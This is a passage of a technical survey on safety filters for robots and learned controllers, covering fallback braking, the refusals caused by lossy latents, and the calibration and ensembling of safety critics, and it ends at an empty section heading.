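*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) criticises the peak on two counts. It allows any number of further violations smaller than the largest one, and it does not require the system to return to safety even when it can. For the cart at rest at 1.3, for example, staying there and backing out both have a peak harm of 0.3, so an exact critic gives them the same score. If the controller proposes to accelerate towards the reward at 2, the equally good action nearest to that proposal is to stay put, and the cart remains outside the wall permanently. A robot arm with the same rule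 could keep pressing against a person after the collision.

Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations over time. In a deterministic system, with a discount factor close enough to 1, this guarantees a return to safety whenever one is possible. However, the sum can favour a deep, short intrusion over a shallower, longer one. Being 20 centimetres too close for half a second adds up to less than being 10 centimetres too close for two seconds, but it may be more likely to break a rib.

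Peak harm also leaves out any smaller harm to a second person. If the robot cannot avoid getting 20 centimetres into one person's space, getting 15 centimetres into another's adds nothing to the peak. The filter could even select an action that takes the robot 19 centimetres into two people's space over one that takes it 20 centimetres into one person's.

The most serious omission is the force of the impact. For the cart, depth is a reasonable substitute for it. Under full braking the overshoot is v²/2, where v is the speed at the wall, so an overshoot of 0.3 means an impact speed of about 0.77, and reducing one reduces the other. Depth and impact speed are not linked this way for a falling humanoid, because a hand that drifts slowly into the person's space can reach the same depth as one that swings into it.

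Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how an industrial specification for contact with robots, ISO/TS 15066, deals with this. It sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body and converts them into a limit on speed. If a robot part with effective mass M moves at speed v and hits a body part with effective mass B, the energy that goes into compressing the tissue is at most

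½ · M B / (M + B) · v²

With masses of 3 and 1 kilograms, an impact at 0.25 metres per second transfers about 0.02 joules, and one at 1 metre per second transfers about 0.38 joules, 16 times as much. Duration also matters, because the specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second as for sustained contact.

Whether a peak or a sum is the better measure depends on the hazard. In the simulated manipulation tasks of *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), excessive forces typically lasted only 50 to 200 milliseconds, so their size was more informative than their duration, while the displacement and tilt of objects built up over time. This supports using the peak for impacts, provided it is the peak force and not a peak distance.

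FAITH's method works with any margin function, so designers could replace the distance with another measure. For emergency braking in a line of vehicles, *How to Brake?* (2025) measures harm by the vehicles' masses and their relative speed at the collision, and counts a touch at zero relative speed as harmless. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes the margin 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the highest acceptable force. With a limit of 100 newtons, a force of 150 newtons gives a margin of −0.5. A robot that used this margin might touch a person gently with its forearm to avoid hitting them hard with its shoulder.

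Such a margin is harder to learn because it stays at 1 until the moment of contact, so the critic cannot learn from near misses, and the training simulation has to model contact with a human body realistically. Pagliarani and colleagues add that the severity of an injury also depends on how fast the force builds up, which part of the body it hits and whether the person can recoil. FAITH's protected regions include none of these factors. Each region is a column of infinite height, so a blow to the head counts the same as an equally deep brush against the shin.

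## A ball that brakes: stopping, and refusals caused by what the critic cannot see

FAITH has to learn how to fall because a humanoid that is losing its balance cannot stop. Many other machines can, so stopping is their obvious fallback action. Mootz and colleagues tested this fallback on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze towards a goal. In each episode, a block occupies one of the maze's seven free cells, chosen at random. The filter receives the ball's position and velocity directly, but only the camera images show the block.

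Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards. A classifier learns to predict which actions are dangerous from recorded episodes of random actions, about 17% of which were dangerous. It is not quite a safety critic, because it predicts only what happens if the ball brakes after the action. An accurate classifier would therefore reject an action after which the ball could still steer round an obstacle but could not stop in time.

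### Why repeated refusals do no harm

Braking is a sound fallback if the system can come to rest and stay there without a failure. Let C be the set of states from which H steps of braking cause no failure and end in a resting state where the system can safely remain. Mootz and colleagues prove that a system in C is still in C after one step of braking.

Suppose braking from a state in C takes the system through the states s₁, s₂, …, s_H. None of them is a failure, and s_H is a safe resting state. Braking for one more step keeps the system at rest, so the next state is also a safe resting state. The H states after s₁ therefore include no failure and end in a safe resting state, so s₁ is also in C.

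The filter can therefore refuse any number of actions in a row, and the system leaves C only if the filter accepts a dangerous action. With calibration at 2%, at most 2% of dangerous proposals get through on average. But if a planner proposes 20 dangerous actions and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 33%.

The proof assumes that outcomes are not random, that the braking rule depends only on the current state, and that the system starts in C. The car that is 1 metre short of its line and going too fast to stop in time is already outside C. For the ball, Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 braking runs, and every one ended at zero speed with no later contact.

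Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, used the same principle for systems with known dynamics. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action if the simulation safely reaches a state where the robot can remain. The fallback must be able to bring the robot to rest, which for a car can be as simple as braking hard. If it could only hold the robot at rest, the filter would never let the robot leave its starting point. When the resting state is unstable, the fallback must also keep the robot there. For example, it has to keep balancing a pole on a cart, because the pole falls over at the slightest disturbance.

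A shared fallback also makes it easier to combine several critics. The lowest score of separate safety critics can be too optimistic because each critic scores the action under its own best plan. If every critic instead scores it under the same plan, braking after the action, the lowest score is exactly the joint score. As with the aircraft that all had to be able to circle to the left, the shared manoeuvre keeps the acceptable set from being empty but makes the filter more cautious.

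All this depends on braking being safe with respect to every hazard. For the car between the wall and the truck, full braking avoids the wall, but the truck then hits the car, so that state is not in C.

### When a stopped machine is not safe

Standing still may not protect against a moving hazard such as the truck. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two standards. Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest whenever a collision happens, which still allows it to stop right in front of something that can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision, so the designer has to assume something about how quickly they react and how hard they can brake.

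*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot can rest safely only at the goal or in a pocket in the side wall, so its fallback is to drive to the pocket. Two of the three filters tested kept sending the robot back there and never let it reach the goal. These two approve the controller's action only if the robot could start its retreat almost immediately. The third filter searches up to ten seconds ahead for a later moment at which the fallback would work. Under this filter, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then continued to the goal. All three filters rely on known dynamics.

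Aircraft that cannot stop need a fallback that keeps them moving. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an F-16 filter whose fallback is a coordinated turn. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), a simulated aircraft's fallback is to circle far enough from a boundary it must not cross, and the filter blends this manoeuvre smoothly with the controller's commands. The proof for braking still applies because it only requires a set of states in which the fallback keeps the system safe, and those states can be circular orbits instead of resting states.

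A stopped machine can also cause harm that its designers did not count as a failure. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over, and some blocked intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo suspended the service. In Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company says its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar incidents, including about ten robotaxis that stopped together in narrow San Francisco streets in 2023 and one that reportedly blocked an ambulance crew near a shooting in Austin in 2026.

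Designers could add a critic that penalizes blocking the road, but stopping in a traffic lane would then fail it. The car would need a different fallback, such as pulling over, and would have to stay in states where that fallback is still possible.

### Two scenes with one latent

A filter that brakes too often is a nuisance, even where braking is safe. The maze experiment shows how an encoder can cause excessive braking. If the encoder maps a safe scene and a dangerous scene to the same latent, a filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action must refuse the action in both scenes to avoid the danger.

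Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes to test for this. The ball, the goal and the action are identical within a pair, but the block sits in a different cell, so the action is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. When the filter used the planner's latent, it gave the same answer for both scenes every time, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but they had trained the encoder that produces this latent without safety labels, and the latent did not encode the block.

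The 116 pairs show that a filter can meet its overall calibration target and still do much worse on one kind of danger. This filter accepted 1.8% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because the filter accepted few of the actions that were dangerous because of the walls.

Better monitoring after the encoder would not help. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a system whose state has two numbers and whose encoder keeps only the first. Suppose the first number stays at 0 and the margin is 1 minus the second. In one run the second number stays at 0. In another it starts at 0.01 and doubles every second, so the system fails within seven seconds. The latent is 0 throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it perfectly. No monitor that uses only latents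 and actions can tell the runs apart, including one that measures disagreement between networks, as in UNISafe. If the hidden number shrank instead of growing, its effect would be limited, and a fixed extra margin could cover it.

Sometimes the information is missing from the observations, so no encoder can recover it. Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the overheating wax, also had a robot arm pour from an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. Spilling rice counted as a failure, so pouring from the empty bottle was always safe. They calibrated two filters, one using only a camera and the other also using a touch sensor, to let through at most 12% of spills. Both let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 trials with the full bottle. With the empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials, but the camera-only filter allowed it in just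 18% because it treated nearly every bottle as full.

Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, whereas the plain camera version had usually failed. But the new filter could not measure the temperature, and it tended to lift the pan earlier than a filter with a real infrared camera.

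### Counting the refusals that a latent forces

Latents are lists of continuous numbers, so recorded data almost never contain two actions with exactly the same latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore sort similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into 9, and call each pairing of a latent group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

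Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action in the data must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. It must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action, including all the safe actions in those cells, and the overlap is exactly the share of safe actions that fall there. A filter that refuses only these cells achieves the minimum.

Suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions, a second contains 30 safe and 1 dangerous, and a third contains 10 safe and 20 dangerous. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one. If the filter is allowed to miss 1 of the 21 dangerous actions, it can accept the second cell and refuse only 10% of the safe actions. The overlap can therefore be much higher than the refusal rate of a filter that is allowed a few misses. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within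 a cell.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It would be 100% with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every action. It is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution but means little as an absolute number.

### Three filters with the same miss rate

Mootz and colleagues compared three latents for a filter. The first is the planner's latent, unchanged. The second comes from adding the safety labels to the world model's training, which should push the planner's encoder to retain information about the block. The third comes from a separate encoder trained on the safety labels, with the world model left unchanged. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained latent and 44–46% for the separate safety latent.

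Each filter ran with the planner after being calibrated to miss 2% of dangerous actions. The table also includes a reference filter that receives the full state, including the block's position. "Stopped" means that the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

| Filter input | Safe recorded actions refused | Episodes stopped | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
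|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 25.9% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 30.2% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 31.8% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 16.1% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder was the best of the three designs at letting the ball reach its goal. It also distinguished 86% of the scene pairs, compared with 10% for the jointly trained latent. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little.

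It is harder to say how many refusals the missing block caused. The full-state filter had all the information and still refused 25.9% of the safe actions, so much of the 30.2% may come from the small classifier rather than from the latent. The separate encoder probably does better partly because it presents the relevant information in a form that a small classifier can use.

The refusal rate on random actions also poorly predicts how well the planner will do. The full-state and planner-latent filters differ by about 4 percentage points in that rate, but the planner-latent filter stopped nearly three times as many episodes. This is probably because a filter with no information about the block has to restrict actions wherever a block could be, including places the ball must pass through.

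The filter with the separate encoder had the most wall contacts, about nine in 150 episodes. A ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. The 2% bound applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and the planner's actions are different. In the planner runs, the filter on the safety latent used a different classifier, one that refused 19.4% of safe recorded actions instead of 16.1%. All the results come from one maze and one world model, and the shares of episodes stopped and goals reached are based on 109 episodes.

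### Several critics refuse more than one

Mootz and colleagues used one classifier for both the walls and the block. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what could happen with four critics, one for each of four hazards. Suppose each critic misses at most 2% of the actions that are dangerous because of its hazard and wrongly refuses 16.1% of safe actions.

The critics' miss rates do not add together. An action that is dangerous because of hazard 1 passes only if all four critics accept it, and critic 1 accepts at most 2% of such actions. The same holds for the other hazards, so the filter misses at most 2% of each type of dangerous action, and at most 2% of any mixture.

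Wrong refusals add up because any one critic can block a safe action. If the four critics make mistakes independently, a safe action passes all of them with probability 0.839⁴, or about 0.496, so the filter refuses about 50% of safe actions. It would refuse 16.1% if all four critics refused the same safe actions, and 64.4% if no two refused the same one. At the planner latent's rate of 30.2% per critic, four independent critics would refuse about 76%.

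Loosening the thresholds would reduce refusals of safe actions, but the critics would miss more dangerous ones. To bring the total share of safe actions refused back to about 16%, each critic could refuse only 4.3%. In the maze, the filter on the safety latent got down to 4.4% only when Mootz and colleagues let it miss 20% of dangerous actions. They trained one classifier on all the hazards, which keeps refusals from accumulating across critics but allows the misses to concentrate on one hazard, as happened with the block.

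Several critics for the *same* hazard can have the opposite effect. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, train several critics independently and intervene only if all of them reject the proposed action. With four independent critics at the rates above, wrong refusals would fall below 0.1%, but misses could rise to 8%, because a single mistaken critic can let a dangerous action through. This rule makes no sense for critics of different hazards, because the car's rear critic accepts full throttle without assessing the danger from the wall.

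### Stopping although another route is open

The ball can get stuck even when the acceptable set is not empty. The filter checks only the action that the planner proposes, so it keeps braking if the planner keeps proposing similar unacceptable actions. Stopping is sometimes the right result, as in the 41 of 150 episodes where the block cut the ball off from its goal. Mootz and colleagues left these episodes out when they counted goals and stops. Stopping is harder to justify when a route to the goal is open and the filter considers only the wrong one.

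Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated this in a car park with four possible destinations. A learned controller proposes four routes at once and gives each a weight. The filter plans one or two seconds ahead with known dynamics (a simple formula for how a car moves) and known, stationary obstacles. It uses no learned critic, so a car cannot stop because of a critic error. In half of the tests, a wall blocked the two routes on the right, which initially had the largest weights. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached a destination.

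| Filter | Blocked, 1 s ahead | Blocked, 2 s ahead | Open, 1 s ahead | Open, 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the route with the largest weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Filters each route separately, then picks one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Considers all routes together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of these runs ended in a collision. Both of the simpler filters failed in every run with the wall. The second filter's failure is more surprising, because the open routes were among its options. It picks the filtered route with the highest reward over the next one or two seconds, which is too short to show that a car will end up waiting at a wall.

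Jun and Joa's own filter searches for the safe path that is most probable under all four routes combined. Suppose the right-hand route has a weight of 0.7 and the left-hand route 0.3, with the same spread around each. Stopping at the wall is 4 standard deviations from the right-hand route, so it scores about 0.7 × e⁻⁸, or 0.0002, if the left-hand route is too far away to add anything. Following the left-hand route scores 0.3, so the filter turns left. A filter that measures only the distance to the right-hand route would stop at the wall if stopping kept the car closer to that route than turning left would.

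Finding a safe path at one step does not guarantee in general that the method will find one at the next, although in this simulation a car can stop within about a tenth of a second. The solver may also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. In one open run with the longer horizon, the car still stalled near an obstacle. Using the idea with learned critics would require checking whole alternative routes with every critic, and each wrong refusal could rule out an open route.

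## How critic errors create false alarms and false hope

An encoder that drops information can cause wrong refusals, as it did in the maze, but critics also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. Some mistakes produce false alarms, in which the filter finds no acceptable action although a safe one exists. Others produce false hope, in which an action passes, or is chosen as the fallback, although it leads to a hazard. Most known remedies reduce false hope, but they often cause more false alarms.

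### How much error an empty set can hide

An action's combined score is its lowest score across the critics. If every learned critic is within e of the exact one for every action in the current state, then the highest combined score is also within e of its exact value.

To prove this, fix an action and let j be the hazard with the lowest exact score. The lowest learned score is at most the learned score for j, which is at most e above the exact one. Swapping the learned and exact scores in this argument shows that the lowest learned score is also at most e too low. So however many critics there are, no action's combined score is off by more than e, and neither is the highest of these scores.

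| Best learned score | Best exact score | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below −e | Negative | The state is infeasible |
| From −e to e | Either sign possible | Nothing |
| Above e | Positive | Each hazard is avoidable after some shared next action, but perhaps not all together |

The composition gap weakens the conclusion in the last row. Even accurate separate critics may rely on different plans after the next action, so they can prove that a state is infeasible but not that it is feasible.

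For the car between the wall and the truck, the best learned score is −0.15. If both critics score every action 0.15 too low, braking at −0.35 has an exact score of 0 for both hazards, and the conflict disappears. If only one critic is wrong, its scores have to be 0.3 too low for the conflict to disappear. An engineer who could show that neither critic ever scores an action 0.15 or more too low would know that a collision is certain.

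When no action passes the filter, the conclusion that no safe action exists can be wrong only if a critic has underrated a safe action. But calibration methods for safety critics usually limit how far a critic overrates actions, because overrating lets unsafe actions through.

### Noise that lowers some scores and raises others

A filter that uses the lowest of its critics' scores can be biased even if their errors average out to zero. Suppose an action's exact score is 0.2 for each of four critics, and the critics' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of four such errors averages about −0.10, so the action's combined score averages about 0.10 instead of 0.2.

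This bias causes false alarms, and it is the reason why wrong refusals accumulate as a filter gains critics.

Searching for the best action has the opposite effect. If one critic scores 100 equally good actions with independent errors of the same size, the highest-scoring action is the one it overrates most, by about 0.25 on average. If all 100 actions have an exact score of −0.2, there is a 90% chance that at least one appears acceptable.

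A filter with several critics has both biases at once. With four critics and 100 equally good actions, the best combined score is on average about 0.06 too high. With ten actions, the two biases almost cancel. So having more candidate actions makes a filter less likely to miss a safe action but more likely to find an unsafe one that looks safe.

Real errors are rarely independent. A network tends to make similar mistakes about similar actions, so 100 small variations on braking may behave like only a few independent draws. Critics that share a latent can also make the same mistake, which weakens the downward bias from taking the minimum. If one hazard is much closer than the others, its critic nearly always has the lowest score, so this bias is small.

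The upward bias also enters training, because the safety Bellman equation takes the highest score over next actions at every update. The minimum in the equation limits the bias by keeping the training target from exceeding the present margin. Designers can also limit it by using one network to pick the next action and another to score it, as Huriot and colleagues did for one of their critics with a method called double Q-learning. A filter could likewise use a second critic to score the fallback action that the first one picks. If the second critic were trained independently, it would not be especially likely to overrate the action that the first overrated most.

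### Why discounting favours the safe verdict

Discounting adds an error that more data cannot remove. The discounted equation gives the present margin a weight of 1 − γ and the undiscounted target a weight of γ. That target is never above the present margin, so including the margin can only raise the result. Raising the next state's value never lowers the present state's value, so the error carries back to earlier states. An exact solution of the discounted equation is therefore never lower than the true safety value and is often higher.

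Suppose the margin stays at 1 for k steps and then drops to −1 for good, whatever the system does. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which is positive once k is large enough. With γ = 0.98, which Huriot and colleagues used, an unavoidable failure gets a positive score if it is at least 35 steps away. With γ = 0.99, it must be at least 69 steps away.

Setting γ to 1 would remove this error but cause another. Consider a resting state with margin 1, where the system can stay indefinitely. Without discounting, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. If the untrained network outputs −5 for this state, the updates never change that value, and the filter has a permanent false alarm. With γ = 0.98, each exact update closes 2% of the gap to the correct value of 1.

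*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids having one number control both stability and accuracy. Its training target combines the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps (about 100 on average in the main setting) with the critic's estimate of what comes after. Sometimes leaving out that estimate makes the updates converge. It also makes the target too optimistic, but this error vanishes as the recorded stretches get longer. On a simulated and a real humanoid, the method separated safe from unsafe states better than discounted training did. However, it evaluates a given controller rather than the best possible one.

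*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount because it covers only a limited number of future steps, but it therefore ignores any failure after the last step. The version by El-Hajj and colleagues, which keeps every sign correct, addresses the problem most directly, though a network trained on it still has ordinary learning errors.

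### Correcting a critic by its worst observed error

An early way to deal with states rated safer than they are was to test the learned controller and raise the safety threshold until the failures stopped. Lin and Bansal (2022) did this in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* for systems with known dynamics, using safety values from a neural network.

They sample states that the network rates as safe and simulate its controller from each one. The highest learned value among the states that lead to failure becomes the new threshold. They then sample again above that threshold and repeat until a whole batch contains no failures, which usually takes three or four rounds. If the batch size N satisfies

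N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + 1 )

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining states is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that takes 75,683 simulated runs. Confidence is cheap here because β appears only inside a logarithm, whereas halving ε doubles the number of runs.

Their test car drives at constant speed and has to steer around a circle. They deliberately stopped training one network early, after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000, and its threshold was 0.3728. The fully trained network's threshold was −0.0016. This negative threshold means the network was slightly too cautious, so the correction enlarged the safe set.

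The method generally reduces missed hazards but adds false refusals. It applies one threshold everywhere, so a few badly overrated states can disqualify many good ones. The undertrained network made most of its dangerous mistakes at one heading, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. When Lin and Bansal sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set grew by 35%. With three cars that had to avoid each other, a uniform correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

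The three-car network learned a joint value. If an engineer corrected separate critics this way, each test would use a controller that avoids only one hazard, so the guarantee would not cover the hazards in combination.

### Calibrating against what the safe controller achieves

A single state that the critic overrates can set Lin and Bansal's threshold. Conformal calibration is less strict because it tolerates a chosen share of errors. Tabbara and colleagues apply it in two stages to a simulated car that must overtake another car while avoiding an oncoming one.

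For the first stage, they take one state from each of 10,000 recorded runs and simulate the learned safe controller from there. The critic's prediction minus the simulated result is the amount by which the critic overrated the state. They then subtract from every score an amount large enough to cover 94% of these errors. If the correction is 1.2, the filter accepts an action only if the critic scores the next state above 1.2.

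They trained five critics that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows the results of 50 runs with each.

| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five together | – | 4% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

Tabbara and colleagues blame critic 2's poor record on excessive caution. They argue that its large correction makes the safe controller take over early, in states unlike those it trained on, where it can behave unpredictably. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits. Critic 2 needs the largest correction because it overrates the safety of states the most, so it may just be a bad critic with a bad controller. The violation rates follow the same order as the corrections, which suggests that the size of the correction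 is itself a useful warning sign.

Combining the five critics protects against a bad one. The ensemble intervenes only if all five reject an action, which reduces false refusals but can increase missed hazards. Here its violation rate was 4%, compared with an average of 8% for the individual critics. When the ensemble intervenes, the critic with the highest corrected score supplies the fallback action. Choosing the critic again at every step gave 4% violations, while keeping the same one until the danger had passed gave 6%, a difference of one run in 50.

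Averaging the critics' scores instead could reduce both kinds of mistake. With five critics, averaging would cut the standard deviation of independent errors from 0.1 to about 0.045. It would not reduce errors that all five share, such as the effect of discounting. With several hazards, an engineer could average the critics' scores for each one and then take the lowest average.

In the second stage, Tabbara and colleagues test the finished filter from N new random starts and count the failures, k. They estimate that a new run has at least a (N − k)/(N + 1) chance of being safe, on average over such tests. With 2 failures in 50 runs, that is 94%. A small test can still mislead, because a filter that fails in 5% of runs has about an 8% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

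This stage doesn't change any decisions, so it reduces neither missed hazards nor false refusals. It is useful because it tests the whole filter under the conditions the filter itself creates. If the filter had several critics, the test would also count failures caused by combining them. But the result is one rate for all runs, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular empty set is a false alarm.

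### Adjusting the threshold while the robot moves

A calibration done in advance becomes unreliable when conditions change. Huriot and colleagues' adaptive conformal filtering, or ACoFi, keeps adjusting the threshold during operation.

After each action, the filter observes the next state and computes the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation. If the result is lower than the score the critic gave the action, the filter records the shortfall. It then sets an allowance q that covers most of the recorded shortfalls, and accepts a proposed action only if

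Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) m(s)

where ε is the safety value that the designer wants to keep in the next state. The last term removes one step's worth of the optimism from discounting. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, an action that led straight to failure scored +0.01. This threshold is at least 0.1, so the filter would reject it. Any optimism already in the value of the next state remains.

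The permitted share of shortfalls that exceed the allowance also changes. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted share by 4 percentage points, and each step without a miss raises it by 1. Four steps without a miss offset one miss, which steers the long-run miss rate towards 20%. If the permitted share starts at 20%, the average miss rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. This bound follows from the update rule, so it holds even if conditions change and the data are not exchangeable.

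However, the guarantee applies to the learned value, which may be a wrong estimate of safety. The results have the same limitation, because the table counts a step as "unsafe" when the learned value fell below the designer's limit, even if there was no collision. The first three rows come from a simulated car whose runs lasted about 600 steps, and the last row comes from a harder driving task with 1,000 steps.

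| Test | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Steps under safe controller, fixed | Steps under safe controller, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random steering errors | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed and steering errors | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| Harder task | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |

ACoFi reduced missed hazards by this measure in every test. In the harder task, it did so without using the safe controller more than the fixed filter did, and it reached about as many goals (1.20 per run against 1.16). Both reached far fewer goals than the unfiltered controller, which reached 5.92 per run.

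The allowance does little to reduce false refusals. It can shrink back to zero after a run of good predictions, but it cannot become negative, because the filter records a shortfall of zero whenever the critic was too pessimistic. If a critic scores every safe action 0.4 too low, the filter will keep blocking those actions.

### Measuring the world model's error directly

ACoFi also misses errors that the critic and its training target share. Cao and Bansal show this with the simulated car on the slippery patch, where disagreement between networks also gave no warning. After the car sped up, ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps. The critic had learned from the same wrong world model that produced the scores for the new states, so its values matched those scores while the car headed for the obstacle.

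Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent that the world model predicted with the latent that the encoder computes from the next image. The distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. Their filter sets a radius from recent distances, using the same kind of adaptive rule as ACoFi. It then searches for the lowest safety value among all latents within that radius of the next predicted latent, and judges the proposed action by that value.

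Using the lowest value in a region can only add refusals, because that value is never higher than the value at the region's centre. The method is meant to add few refusals when the world model is accurate. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latents that correspond to no real situation. At the start, when no recent errors are available, the filter uses the full radius.

In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, the method had the fewest failures when the world model's timing was unaltered and its images weren't delayed. With altered timing or delayed images, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi, but it left more tasks unfinished. Cao and Bansal argue that this is a good trade because a toppled vase, unlike an interrupted task, is irreversible.

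They also replayed recordings of a real robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius in up to 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time, and this bound is guaranteed to hold in only 75% of runs. The bound also applies to errors in the latent, not to failures. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

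### Caution can empty the set

Lowering every score by q leaves no acceptable action whenever the best combined score is below q, and overly cautious thresholds can have the same effect. Corrections that reduce missed hazards therefore make false alarms more likely when even the best action has only a small safety margin.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to make their critic cautious only where that is useful. The critic adds up expected costs instead of tracking the worst margin, and it guides training rather than filtering actions. Earlier "conservative" critics raised their cost estimates broadly, but this one raises them mainly where it is uncertain and doubles the effect where the predicted cost is above average.

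In one simulated driving task, it earned a higher reward than the conservative critic (6.38 versus 5.48) at a slightly higher cost (6.01 versus 5.57), with large variation between runs. The benefit was clearer in another task, where the error in how the predicted cost changed from place to place fell from 1.95 to 0.10. That would help a filter that looks for a safer direction. A safety critic with a worst-case margin could use the same idea, but these experiments do not test it.

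### When more data brings back a certified action

Sometimes the acceptable set is empty only because the system's model of its own dynamics is too uncertain. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem the system can solve by experimenting.

Their filter uses a known control barrier function h, but the system's dynamics are unknown. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how fast h will change under each action and how uncertain that prediction is. The filter accepts an action only if the prediction minus its uncertainty meets the barrier constraint. With little data, the uncertainty can be so large that no action qualifies.

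In that case, the system instead takes the action with the highest prediction *plus* uncertainty. Suppose h has to rise by at least 0.1 per second. The model predicts 0.1 ± 0.1 for coasting and 0.2 ± 0.5 for braking, so neither action is certain to be good enough. Adding the uncertainty gives 0.2 for coasting and 0.7 for braking, so the system brakes. Measuring the result improves the model whether or not braking works well. UNISafe, by contrast, treats an unfamiliar action as a failure.

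Capone and colleagues prove that if the system takes measurements often enough, then with high probability an acceptable action reappears before the system can reach the edge of the safe set. The proof needs a limit on how fast the state can change, which determines the time available, and a limit on how complicated the dynamics are, which determines the number of measurements required. It also assumes that in every state some action satisfies the barrier constraint by a positive margin. The method can therefore remove apparent infeasibility, but it does not help in a state that is truly infeasible.

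In simulation, a car with cruise control and no prior model had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At first it often had no certified action, but after about six seconds it no longer needed to experiment. A quadrotor with a partial model of its dynamics reached that point in about two seconds. Both stayed safe throughout. When measurements were less frequent, the optimistic rule failed less often than random experiments.

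These systems took a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second, which few real robots could match. The quadrotor is also the only case with two barrier functions, and its experiments alternated between them. Learning to satisfy each constraint does not guarantee that a single action satisfies both. The car between the wall and the truck may not have time to experiment.

### Impossible states and unlearned ones

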